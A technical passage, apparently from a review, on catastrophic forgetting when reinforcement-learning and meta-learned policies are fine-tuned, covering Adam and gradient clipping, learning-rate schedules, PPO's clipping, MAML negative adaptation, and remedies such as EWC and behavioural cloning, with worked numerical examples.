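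A clipping threshold that affects only occasional large gradients changes Adam's behaviour, but does not always reduce movement. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 100 for one step and returns to 1. With the default settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the jump produces a step of about 3.3α instead of the usual α. Its effect on the average m fades within a few dozen steps, but its effect on v lasts for thousands, and the larger denominator shortens every step in the meantime. Over the next thousand steps the weight moves about 410α in total. Clipping the jump to 1 would have prevented the large step, but the weight would have moved 1,000α, more than twice as far.

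Outliers of this kind are common in reinforcement learning. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, studied PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on eight simulated control tasks. Its gradients became more prone to extreme values as training went on. At the first step on each new batch, these values came mainly from the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. When they replaced PPO's clipping rules with an average that resists outliers, it performed close to standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks. This supports their view that clipping helps mainly by limiting the effect of outliers.

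Adam becomes sensitive to the scale of gradients when they are as small as ε. A weight whose gradient is steadily equal to ε takes a step of α/2, and one whose gradient is a tenth of ε takes a step of α/11. For a policy with a million weights, a gradient of length 0.5 averages 0.0005 per weight, so the clipping threshold would have to fall to about 0.00001 before ε mattered much. Larger models reach this point at higher thresholds. With 4 billion weights, a threshold of 0.001 reduces the typical gradient per weight to about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. This may be why *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that clipping slowed a language model of that size markedly only at thresholds of 0.001 and below. *FAdam* (2024) cites advice to lower ε to $10^{-15}$ for large models, which would make even these thresholds largely ineffective.

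An operator can limit how far the weights move by clipping the update instead of the gradient. *Adafactor* (2018) divides the proposed update U by max(1, RMS(U)/d) before multiplying it by the learning rate α, where RMS(U) is the root mean square of U's entries and d is the threshold. A step over n weights then has length at most αd√n. The limit on total movement still grows with the number of steps, as it does for plain gradient descent.

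### A lower rate with more steps

Lowering the learning rate shortens each step under both Adam and gradient descent. But the policy then needs more steps to learn the new task, and together these can move the parameters just as far.

This is easy to check with the AppleRetrieval agent, which is pretrained only on the return trip. While it sees only outward moves, its two weights move along a fixed line. The learning rate changes how quickly they move along the line but not its direction. The table shows the agent's progress from w = −1 and b = −2 with c = 0.5, using the exact gradient of the expected reward for one outward move.

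| Learning rate | Steps | Correct outward move | Correct return move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 190 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1,900 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The slower run in the second row retains much more of the return trip, but it has barely learned the outward one. Stopping the faster run after 19 steps would have produced the same policy. Once each run reaches 0.97 on the outward trip, the two have forgotten the return trip equally.

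The same argument applies to larger networks as long as the steps are small. Gradient descent then follows an almost continuous path, and its position along the path depends on the product Nα. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leads to nearly the same point. To first order, a lower rate therefore doesn't reduce forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Taking fewer updates of the same kind doesn't either, because it only stops the policy earlier on the same path.

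Restricting which weights can change, by contrast, changes the path that training takes. If the AppleRetrieval agent trains only w and keeps b at −2, it reaches 0.97 on the outward trip at w = −11, and its return trip improves from 0.92 to more than 0.99. If it trains only b, it reaches 0.97 on the outward trip at b = 3, but the return trip falls to 0.08. Training only w moves the weights a distance of 10, farther than the 4.5 of unrestricted training, which caused severe forgetting. It is obvious which weight to freeze in a two-weight policy, but not in a deep network.

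### How curvature can break the tie

The continuous-path argument becomes less accurate as steps grow. In Zheng and colleagues' bound for a training run, the curvature term is proportional to α²N. If Nα stays fixed, this term shrinks in proportion to α, so a tenfold lower rate with ten times as many steps cuts it to a tenth. Sampling noise adds to the old loss in much the same way. Its random contributions partly cancel over many small steps, but the robot has to collect ten times as many batches of episodes.

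The effect of curvature is clearest when a step overshoots the minimum. Suppose the policy has a single weight x, with a quarry loss of ½x² and an ice loss of ½(x − 1)². Pretraining has left it at x = 1, where the ice loss is zero. One gradient step on the quarry loss at a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to 0.9, while one step at 1.9 moves it past the quarry minimum to −0.9. The quarry loss is 0.405 after either step, but the ice loss is 0.005 after the small step and 1.805 after the large one.

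Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, propose a similar explanation for forgetting in language models. They measured how the loss and the internal features of a model with a billion weights changed along each of its first 100 fine-tuning steps. The fine-tuning loss followed a convex curve on average, so moving further along a step brought smaller and smaller improvements, while the change in the features grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Larger steps therefore changed the features more for each unit of improvement. In their experiments, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had forgotten more by the time they reached the same training loss.

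With only one weight, this advantage disappears if training continues, because both runs eventually settle at x = 0. A large network usually has many solutions to the new task, and the step size can influence which one it finds. Rofin and colleagues showed this in a simplified network with 100 features. Some features were useful only for pretraining, some only for fine-tuning and some for both, and there was too little fine-tuning data to determine a unique solution. Small and large steps both brought the training loss almost to zero, but large steps erased much more of the features useful only for pretraining.

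Whether a learning rate counts as small depends on the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. Gradient descent becomes unstable in a direction when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature in that direction. Rofin and colleagues also found that starting from a sharper pretrained model had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning rate, and that sharpness grew when pretraining ended with a falling learning rate. A meta-learned policy whose training ended this way might therefore need a lower fine-tuning rate than an earlier checkpoint, but their evidence comes from supervised language models.

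A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting at equal performance, but theory doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, the AppleRetrieval agent doesn't benefit from curvature, because all its early updates lie on one line.

### A limit that depends on the current loss

Prashant and colleagues derive a bound on the forgetting that a single step can cause. If $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step i and $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch of new training data, then

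$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. For small learning rates the first term dominates, so the possible harm is of order $\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}$.

The proof first expands the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to an old answer. One step changes it by at most $\eta_i G\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac12\eta_i^2 H\lVert g\rVert^2$, where g is the new task's gradient, G limits the slope of the log-probability and H limits its curvature. The next part connects g to the loss. For a network whose outputs are probabilities from a softmax, the cross-entropy gradient is

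$$g = J^{\top}(p - q)$$

Here p is the vector of the network's probabilities, q is the target distribution, and J is the Jacobian of the pre-softmax outputs with respect to the weights. By Pinsker's inequality, the length of p − q is at most $\sqrt{2L_i}$. If the norm of J is at most M, then $\lVert g\rVert \le M\sqrt{2L_i}$, and substituting this into the expansion gives the theorem.

When a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11, so the length of p − q is at most 0.46. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and the limit is 2.15. The limit on the gradient therefore shrinks as the probability of the correct answer rises.

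With a constant learning rate, the bound is therefore loosest early in fine-tuning, when the loss is high. To keep the leading term constant, Prashant and colleagues set

$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_i}}$$

The first term becomes C₁κ and the second C₂κ². A loss of 4 gives a rate of κ/2 and a loss of 0.25 gives 2κ, so the rate rises as the network learns. Standard schedules usually lower it after a short warm-up. The practical version uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 0.00005. In language-model experiments, the schedule reduced forgetting by 93% on average while matching the new-task performance of standard fine-tuning.

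The theorem doesn't fully explain that result. Over T steps, the bound on total forgetting is of order Tκ, so a smaller κ doesn't lower the bound if training needs proportionally more steps. Prashant and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier theoretical argument for small fixed learning rates. Their proof also replaces the inner product of the old and new gradients with the product of their lengths, so the bound doesn't depend on whether the tasks conflict. If steps are small and follow the gradient of the whole training set, the schedule only changes how fast training moves along the same path. The benefit must then come from effects this approximation leaves out, such as curvature, sampling noise or the behaviour of the optimiser.

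The proof relies on several assumptions, some of which fail in reinforcement learning:

- **Bounded inputs, weights and activation derivatives.** These are plausible for a finite run on a robot with limited sensor ranges. Under clipped gradient descent, the movement limit even guarantees bounded weights.
- **A softmax network.** This suits a policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions, as in many computer games. A walking robot usually draws its motor commands from a normal distribution instead. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the mean command is then (a − μ)/s², where a is the command, μ its mean and s the standard deviation. For a command two standard deviations from the mean, this is 20 at s = 0.1 and 200 at s = 0.01, so no fixed limit holds as the policy becomes more certain.
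- **Plain gradient descent.** The theorem needs a small gradient to produce a small step, and Adam removes that connection. The experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the gap between theory and practice already exists for language models.
- **Cross-entropy loss.** This is the most serious failure, because the robot has no correct action to serve as the target q. A policy gradient multiplies the slope of the log-probability by the advantage, and the advantage can be large or negative at any stage of training. If the advantages in a batch average zero, PPO's policy objective is also zero at the start of the update, while its gradient may be large.

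The schedule could still work for a robot if some other quantity indicated when its updates were likely to be large. But the policy objective cannot simply replace $L_i$, and neither the theorem nor the experiments cover meta-learned policies.

### PPO's clipping is a different operation

PPO has its own clipping rule, which is easy to confuse with gradient-norm clipping. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it so that an agent could take several gradient steps on the same batch of experience without changing its policy too much. It compares the probability of each sampled action under the current policy with its probability under the policy that collected the batch:

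$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{batch}}(a \mid s)}$$

The algorithm then maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where A is the advantage. This ε is unrelated to Adam's constant, and a typical value is 0.2. If an action turned out well, the objective rewards raising its probability by up to 20% and gives no reward for going further. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues found an average normalised score of 0.82 with this rule and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty, where 0 represents a random policy.

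Gradient-norm clipping limits the norm of a batch's combined gradient, while PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push an individual action's probability ratio further outside the clipping interval. Updates for other actions can still push the ratio outside that interval. PPO's clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, when every ratio equals 1. Many PPO implementations use both.

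The ratio uses the policy at the start of the current iteration as its reference, and the algorithm replaces that reference with the latest policy after every batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as constraining how much the policy can change "in a single update". This matters for forgetting because changes can accumulate across iterations. An action that the pretrained policy chose 90% of the time could lose 20% of its remaining probability in each iteration without leaving the permitted range, and after 20 iterations the policy would choose it only 1% of the time.

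The rule also uses only the states in the current batch. While the robot trains in the quarry, PPO calculates no ratios for ice, so updates to shared weights can change its behaviour on ice without any clipping. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version with a KL-divergence penalty, but that penalty also measures departure from the latest policy. A KL penalty works as a retention loss only if its reference stays fixed at the pretrained policy, and it protects behaviour on ice directly only if it compares the two policies on states that include ice.

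## Experiments that adapt meta-learned policies to one task

Researchers who adapt a meta-learned policy to a single task usually measure its performance on that task but rarely retest it on earlier ones. Their experiments therefore provide much more evidence about whether adaptation works than about how much the policy forgets. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, before researchers shifted their attention towards policies that adapt in context.

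### Adaptation steps that lower the return

Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, found that an adaptation step can fail even on the task that supplied its data. They used MAML to meta-train policies for two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Ant, with a different target speed in each task. They then collected about 20 trajectories with each policy at one target speed, took a single gradient step and compared returns before and after.

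The step raised the return at most speeds, including some outside the meta-training range. But returns fell for target speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 on Half-Cheetah and 0.6 to 1.6 on Ant. These speeds were within the meta-training range, and the starting policy's return was already highest there.

Deleu and Bengio suggest that meta-training had overspecialised the starting policy, making it so good at some speeds that the gradient step could not improve it further. MAML's objective allows this because it depends only on the return after the step. A second experiment, in which the robots had to run either forward or backward, is consistent with this explanation. Half-Cheetah's starting policy was much better at running backward, and the step helped it little in that direction. Ant's starting policy had no such bias and improved equally in both directions. Neither robot became severely worse in this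 experiment.

Sampling noise is a plausible reason why the step does harm, since overspecialisation explains only why it cannot help. Suppose the policy has a single weight x, its running speed, and its return at target speed v is −(x − v)². The true gradient is 2(v − x), but a small batch of trajectories estimates it with a random error, whose standard deviation here is 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.5, one step takes the policy to the target speed on average, with a typical error of 0.25. The step therefore greatly improves a policy that starts far from the target, but on average it worsens one that starts within 0.25 of it. The table shows expected returns for a starting speed of 0.85.

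| Target speed | Before the step | After, learning rate 0.5 | After, learning rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 1.05 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 2.00 | −1.32 | −0.06 | −0.35 |

At the higher learning rate, the policy gets worse for targets between 0.6 and 1.1. The starting speed and noise level in this example were chosen to reproduce the Half-Cheetah range, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The lower rate harms the policy less for targets near 0.85 but leaves it much further from a target of 2. Collecting more trajectories would reduce the noise without leaving the policy further from that target.

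The same example illustrates forgetting. A policy that has adapted to a target speed of 2 does well there, but its expected return at 0.85 has dropped from 0 to about −1.4. Deleu and Bengio did not test their adapted policies on other target speeds, so they showed negative adaptation but did not measure forgetting.

They also tried to prevent the problem during meta-training. If Γ is the return before the step minus the return after it, a task is safe when Γ is zero or less with high probability. They added this requirement to MAML's objective as a constraint:

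$$\Pr\left(\Pr(\Gamma \le 0) \ge 1-\beta\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability covers repeated runs on one task, and the outer one covers tasks. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the adapted policy would have to do at least as well as the starting policy in 95% of runs, on at least 90% of tasks. In early experiments, the constraint did not significantly reduce negative adaptation. Deleu and Bengio note that the constrained problem is hard to optimise, so the requirement may still be sound. Even if the constraint had worked, it would have protected performance only on the task being adapted to.

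Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, found a different pattern in a simulated humanoid that had to run in a given direction. They meta-trained it with MAML on several ranges of directions and again took one gradient step. Policies that performed strongly before the step still did afterwards, while poor ones stagnated or, more often, got worse (negative adaptation). The researchers also tried choosing the training tasks with a learned curriculum, which favoured tasks where a classifier could tell the policy's behaviour before the step from its behaviour after. The curriculum slightly improved final performance but did not help with negative adaptation.

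This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the step did harm where the policy was already best. Part of the difference may come from the analysis. Mehta and colleagues compared final performance with the change in performance, which itself depends on the final score. A lucky final score therefore raises both, which creates some correlation by chance. Deleu and Bengio grouped their results by target speed, which avoids this problem. Together, the two studies show that a single step can do harm, but not which policies are most at risk. Mehta and colleagues adapted the starting policy separately to each direction and did not test the adapted policies on the other directions.

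Later adaptation steps can also undo the benefit of the first. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, meta-trained a robot-arm policy with one adaptation step per task, then adapted it to new tasks with up to three steps. On drawer opening and shelf placing, the first step raised returns strongly, but further steps either raised them less or lowered them. Door closing improved more slowly but kept improving with each step. Atamuradov attributes the declines to MAML training the policy to adapt in a single step. In their original evaluation of MAML, Finn and colleagues used a smaller step size after the first step.

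The policy sometimes earned a higher return without completing the task. Its final success rate averaged 13.2% on new tasks and was zero on shelf placing, despite the strong first step. It succeeded 21.0% of the time on its training tasks, but this figure doesn't measure retention, because Atamuradov did not adapt the policy to a new task and then retest it on the old ones.

### Training for millions of steps

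Fine-tuning a robot for a quarry would take far more than three gradient steps. Xiong and colleagues came closer to this amount of training when they used 2 to 10 million frames of experience per task to improve the poor performance of RL² and VariBAD on new tasks.

Fine-tuning may have succeeded only because the policy lost its old search pattern, which would have kept it from learning the new task. In one example, VariBAD had learned to look for goals on the left and then faced a goal on the right. With fixed weights, it kept going left. Once training changed its weights, it began to explore at random and sometimes reached the correct side. MAML explored only in its original direction, so it never found a reward and its gradient stayed at zero.

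Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned the memory-based policies on tasks from the original distribution, which the policies could already handle. VariBAD's performance dropped on some of these tasks, especially those with sparse rewards. This is the closest published result to negative adaptation in a memory-based policy. The researchers describe the drop as slight, and they measured it on the same task they were fine-tuning on, so it doesn't show whether VariBAD got worse at other tasks.

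Their main scores would also miss some failures on the new task itself. They smoothed each learning curve and took its highest point, so a policy that peaked early and then collapsed would score the same as one that stayed at its peak.

Another comparison suggests that training on one environment may weaken the use of memory. RL² scored 0.52 for finding a goal on a circle after training on a single new task, but 0.84 after further meta-training on many new tasks. With sparse rewards, the scores were 0.42 and 0.71. Xiong and colleagues suggest that varied experience helps the network infer which task it faces, while a single environment lets it overfit. This fits the theory that a constant task makes memory unnecessary. But they calculated the single-task and multi-task scores against different baselines, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. They also did not check whether the network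 fine-tuned on one goal could still find others, which would have been a direct test.

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether meta-learning gives a better starting point than ordinary training on many tasks. They compared multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning against three meta-learning methods, RL², Reptile and PEARL. Reptile takes several gradient steps on a task, then moves the starting weights partway towards the resulting weights. PEARL infers a description of the task from recent experience. The researchers kept the weights of PEARL and RL² fixed at test time in the main comparison.

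The results varied with how much the tasks had in common:

- **Coinrun**, a video game with many generated levels. After 2 million steps on each of 20 unseen levels, the fine-tuned multi-task policy performed best. Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve.
- **RLBench**, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On five held-out tasks, without any demonstrations, multi-task pretraining and fine-tuning matched Reptile. It did much better than PEARL or training from scratch.
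- **Atari**, a collection of video games with little overlap. Training from scratch was competitive with every form of pretraining. A Reptile policy pretrained on ten games had a clear advantage on Assault but fell behind on Ms Pacman and Beam Rider.

In the experiments by Mandi and colleagues, one image is enough to identify the task, so a network gains little from learning to use its memory. The weak results of PEARL and RL² therefore don't directly apply to a robot that has to infer friction or a worn joint from experience. PEARL also did much better after fine-tuning on three Atari games, where it performed about as well as the other fine-tuned agents.

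In an appendix to the same study, the researchers fine-tuned the multi-task policy for three RLBench tasks, training either on the new task alone or on a mixture of new and old tasks. The policy did better on the new task when trained on it alone. The researchers suggest that this lets the agent forget skills it doesn't need, while the mixture requires enough capacity to remember everything. Another possibility is that the mixture left less training for the new task.

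Before fine-tuning, Mandi and colleagues' multi-task policies succeeded on 61% to 69% of attempts at their training tasks. The researchers did not report scores on those tasks after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much the policies forgot in exchange for this improvement. The robot-arm policy first selects a coarse region of the scene and then attends to finer detail within it. Fine-tuning only the part that handles the detail worked almost as well as fine-tuning both parts, but the experiment didn't measure whether it preserved more of the old skills.

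Broader pretraining can make fine-tuning much more effective. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for 5 billion steps on randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. In each level, the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching any red shape. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the agent on each large, hand-designed level held out of training. This closely resembles preparing one policy for one deployment environment, but the agent was not meta-learned in the strict sense because it had no memory and had not been trained for fast adaptation.

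On average across the large levels, fine-tuned agents did better than agents trained from scratch. On difficult versions of two standard walking and hopping tasks, fine-tuned agents became competent, while agents trained from scratch did not do so consistently. The pretrained agent could not solve either level before fine-tuning. However, on a level called Thruster-Large-Obstacles, fine-tuned agents learned more slowly than agents trained from scratch, for reasons the experiment does not establish.

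The largest gain came on Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained from scratch for 1 billion steps never reached the goal. The pretrained agent succeeded about 5% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could reinforce those successes, and the agent soon solved the level reliably. Matthews and colleagues stress that this kind of result occurred on only 2 of their 74 hand-designed levels.

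They did not retest the fine-tuned copies on other levels. Their standard training settings included a learning rate of 0.00005 and a gradient-norm threshold of 0.5, and Mandi and colleagues used the same threshold on Coinrun. Neither group varied these settings during fine-tuning, so the successful runs do not show whether either setting helped.

Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh (2026), in *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems*, applied a variant of Reptile to controllers that charge and discharge energy storage in buildings. On an unseen building, their controller reached a set level of reward after about 70,000 steps. A controller pretrained on one building needed about 250,000 steps, and one trained from scratch needed 400,000. RL² was stable but barely improved during the test. The advantage of meta-training depended on how similar the buildings were,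 and meta-training on the least similar groups gave worse results than random starting weights.

This system is less prone to losing an old policy because Zangato and colleagues gave each new building a freshly initialised actor, the part of the network that chooses actions. They transferred only the critic, which estimates future reward, and the layers that process observations. During meta-training, they also stored each building's actor and reloaded it when that building came up again. This kept the actor from being overwritten, though changes to the shared layers could still make it work less well. They did not measure this effect because they did not return to earlier buildings after adapting to a new one.

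### The missing retention test

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a memory-based meta-learned policy on one environment and then measured its performance on the earlier tasks. Several experiments include part of such a test.

In a separate run, Matthews and colleagues tested whether an agent kept its earlier skills. They trained it on small puzzles for 5 billion steps, on medium ones for 1 billion and then on small ones for another billion. Performance on held-out medium puzzles rose during the second stage and fell during the third. They interpret the fall as forgetting or a loss of plasticity (the ability to keep learning). Forgetting is the more direct explanation, because the agent had stopped training on medium puzzles. But this was a single run, and the last stage used many different small puzzles instead of one environment. The agent also had no memory, so the experiment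 could not test what happens to in-context adaptation.

Redovian (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Discrete World Models for Adaptive Load Balancing*, trained a recurrent agent to assign computing jobs to servers and tested it on easy, medium and hard workloads after every training episode. The recurrent agent's performance remained stable and gradually improved, while that of a standard agent without recurrence declined. Redovian attributes the decline to catastrophic forgetting and the stability to the recurrent agent's resistance to forgetting.

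The training schedule makes both conclusions uncertain. Redovian sampled workloads from the whole range throughout training, so the recurrent agent never had to retain a skill without practice. The other agent may have declined because its training was unstable. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Redovian cites a 2024 study by de Lara and colleagues in which recurrent policies forgot earlier tasks when trained on one task after another, which suggests that a hidden state alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

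*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports forgetting scores for agents that learn sequences of robot-arm tasks. One network learns each new task quickly, and a second consolidates knowledge after each task ends. Both networks learn during the sequence, so the experiment doesn't start with a policy that has already learned to adapt across a task distribution.

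The gap partly reflects how researchers have defined the problem. According to *CoMPS* (2021), earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning generally studied how well a policy adapts to a single new task after a long period of meta-training. For that purpose, the adapted copy can be discarded. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) divides research on forgetting in meta-learning into two areas. One adds new classes to a classifier that must remember its original ones, and the other continues meta-learning as the task distribution changes. Neither area covers fine-tuning a meta-learned policy on one environment and keeping the result.

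Recent work on in-context adaptation leaves the weights fixed, so there is less reason to test for forgetting. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026), for example, trains a network on the learning histories of other agents. The network repeatedly compresses its own experience into a long-term memory, which lets it use much shorter contexts than the method the paper builds on, while generally matching or exceeding that method's performance. It may still lose information during compression.

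The missing experiment could start from the fine-tuned RL² and VariBAD policies that Xiong and colleagues studied. After training each policy on one task, researchers would test it on a sample of its original tasks, with its new weights fixed and its memory empty. Its return in the first episode would show how much of its initial behaviour remained, and the improvement over later episodes would show whether it could still adapt. Running the original policy on the same tasks would provide a baseline.

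## Experiments that test what a fine-tuned policy has lost

Researchers have fine-tuned pretrained policies on a narrower or different environment and then measured what the policies could still do elsewhere, but this test is missing for meta-learned policies. The results show how earlier skills disappear, but not whether an ability to adapt disappears with them.

### Overfitting to part of a familiar task

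Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints that has to move its tip to a goal. *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on goals within 0.2 metres and then fine-tuned them on goals within 0.1 metres. The arm's physics stayed the same and fine-tuning added no new goals, but the agents became unstable and did much worse on the original range. They had stopped practising on about three quarters of that range, because halving a circle's radius quarters its area.

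This is a clear case of overfitting, since the new environment required nothing that conflicted with the old skills, and a policy that is good across the whole circle is also good in the middle of it. The agents got worse at the outer goals because they were no longer trained on them, and their return during fine-tuning could not show this decline.

El Mabsout and colleagues also changed the gravity in two other simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Performance under the original gravity fell in these tasks too. Across their benchmark tasks, forgetting appeared within a few updates.

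They explain one way this can happen with a drone that earns reward for staying near a set position and for using little power:

$$R = w_d R_d + w_p R_p$$

While the drone hovers, the position reward $R_d$ stays close to its maximum of 1. If nearly all the data come from hovering, only the power reward $R_p$ differs between actions, and it favours switching the motors off. The data would not show that this is a mistake until the drone began to fall.

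A test on a real drone, held by a light tether, showed a milder version of the problem. The researchers fine-tuned a simulation-trained controller mostly on commands for slow rotation, below 50 degrees per second, with occasional commands above 100. The controller forgot how to follow the fast commands. It sometimes regained control and then lost it again, with errors that grew exponentially. A robot that practises only on a quarry's flat floor could fail in the same way when it first has to jump aside.

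Their remedy, called anchor critics, keeps a second estimate of future reward, based on stored experience from the simulator. If $Q_{\text{new}}$ is the estimate for the real drone and $Q_{\text{old}}$ the one for the simulator, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, training raises the average of

$$Q_{\text{new}} \cdot Q_{\text{old}}^{\,w}$$

where w sets how much the old environment counts. With w = 1, scores of 0.6 and 0.6 give a product of 0.36, while 1.0 and 0.2 give only 0.20, although both pairs have the same sum. The product therefore discourages the policy from sacrificing one environment for the other. In Reacher and the two gravity tasks, anchored agents improved on the new environment and stayed close to their earlier performance on the old one.

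On the free-flying drone, 15 steps of anchored adaptation cut the average current from 13.7 to 7.2 amperes. Tracking error rose from 12.6 to 14.1, so the drone flew more smoothly and efficiently but no more accurately. Anchoring fails when the two tasks conflict. A pendulum trained to lean left and then fine-tuned with an anchor to lean right stood upright, which satisfied neither goal.

### One climate after another

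In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to heat and cool a simulated office, first in a cool climate, then in a mixed one and finally in a hot one. It performed worse in every climate than a controller trained only there, but the gap was smallest in the hot climate. A second controller, trained in the reverse order, did much better than the first in the cool climate and worse in the other two.

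Recency explains the advantage better than the hot climate being easier to learn, because the advantage moved to whichever climate came last. Manjavacas and colleagues did not retest the controller after each stage, but the first stage resembled the training of a single-climate controller, so that controller's score is a fair estimate of performance before forgetting.

The effect is modest, and the evidence for it is weak. In the cool climate, even a controller trained only in the hot climate scored −0.258 per step, slightly worse than the −0.226 scored by one trained in the cool climate. All the experiments used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

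### Four ways to keep old skills

The most detailed experiments come from Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, which introduced the CLOSE and FAR regions and the AppleRetrieval example. The paper compares plain fine-tuning with four remedies for forgetting. In the formulas, θ* and π* are the pretrained weights and policy, and θ and $\pi_\theta$ are the current ones.

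- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** penalises movement in the weights that most affected the old policy's choices. The added loss is $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$, where $F_i$ is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the old policy's actions with respect to weight i.
- **Behavioural cloning** stores states from pretraining and penalises any change in behaviour on them. The added loss is the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))$ over the stored states s.
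- **Kickstarting** uses the same divergence but averages it over the states that the current policy visits during fine-tuning.
- **Episodic memory** mixes old experience into the new training data. It suits only algorithms that can learn from data collected by another policy, which excludes PPO.

EWC and behavioural cloning are more closely related than they look. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show that close to the old weights, the average divergence on old states is approximately

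$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

if one ignores interactions between weights. EWC can therefore approximate behavioural cloning without storing any old states. The approximation worsens as the weights move away, and it misses harm that comes from several weights changing together. But it is still more informative than the plain distance that gradient clipping limits, because it counts movement in a sensitive weight more heavily.

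### Skills that the agent needs later

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple room by room and rarely earns a reward. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. This created a state coverage gap, meaning that the policy started fine-tuning knowing only a later part of the task.

The researchers placed the agent directly in Room 7 at intervals during fine-tuning to see what it had kept. Under plain fine-tuning, its success rate there fell considerably while the agent was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, the rate stayed close to its original level throughout.

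Behavioural cloning also gave the highest return on the whole game. The agent with EWC learned faster than the one with plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower return, so protecting Room 7 was not enough to achieve the highest return. The agent with behavioural cloning explored more rooms than the plainly fine-tuned one, which may mean that plain fine-tuning had also weakened a general ability to explore.

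In the robot task, a simulated arm had to complete four stages in one episode: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a peg out of a wall and pushing an object around a wall. The pretrained policy succeeded every time on the last two stages but had not learned the first two. When fine-tuned with behavioural cloning, it completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch.

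The robot arm's forgetting is more surprising because its network had a separate output layer for each stage, and Kwapong's digit classifiers forgot little when every task had its own outputs. Training on the hammer task could not change the output layer for pushing around the wall, so the damage must have come through the shared hidden layers.

Longer delays made the forgetting worse. The table shows how much pretraining helped the arm on the final stage when one to four unfamiliar stages came before the two known ones. A score of 1 means the arm succeeded from the start of fine-tuning, and 0 means it learned no faster than an untrained network.

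| Unfamiliar stages first | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

With a single unfamiliar stage, most of the benefit was already gone, and the uncertainty range for plain fine-tuning included zero in every row. Behavioural cloning prevented this with few examples. The main experiments stored 10,000 states, but 100 were enough to keep good performance, though it dropped more at the beginning.

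Wołczyk and colleagues also ran a control in which the known stages came first. Plain fine-tuning then did as well as the remedies, and sometimes slightly better. The arm practised its old skills in every episode, so it had no chance to forget them. This supports their explanation, since a general instability in fine-tuning would have hurt performance in either order.

### A policy that is nearly good enough

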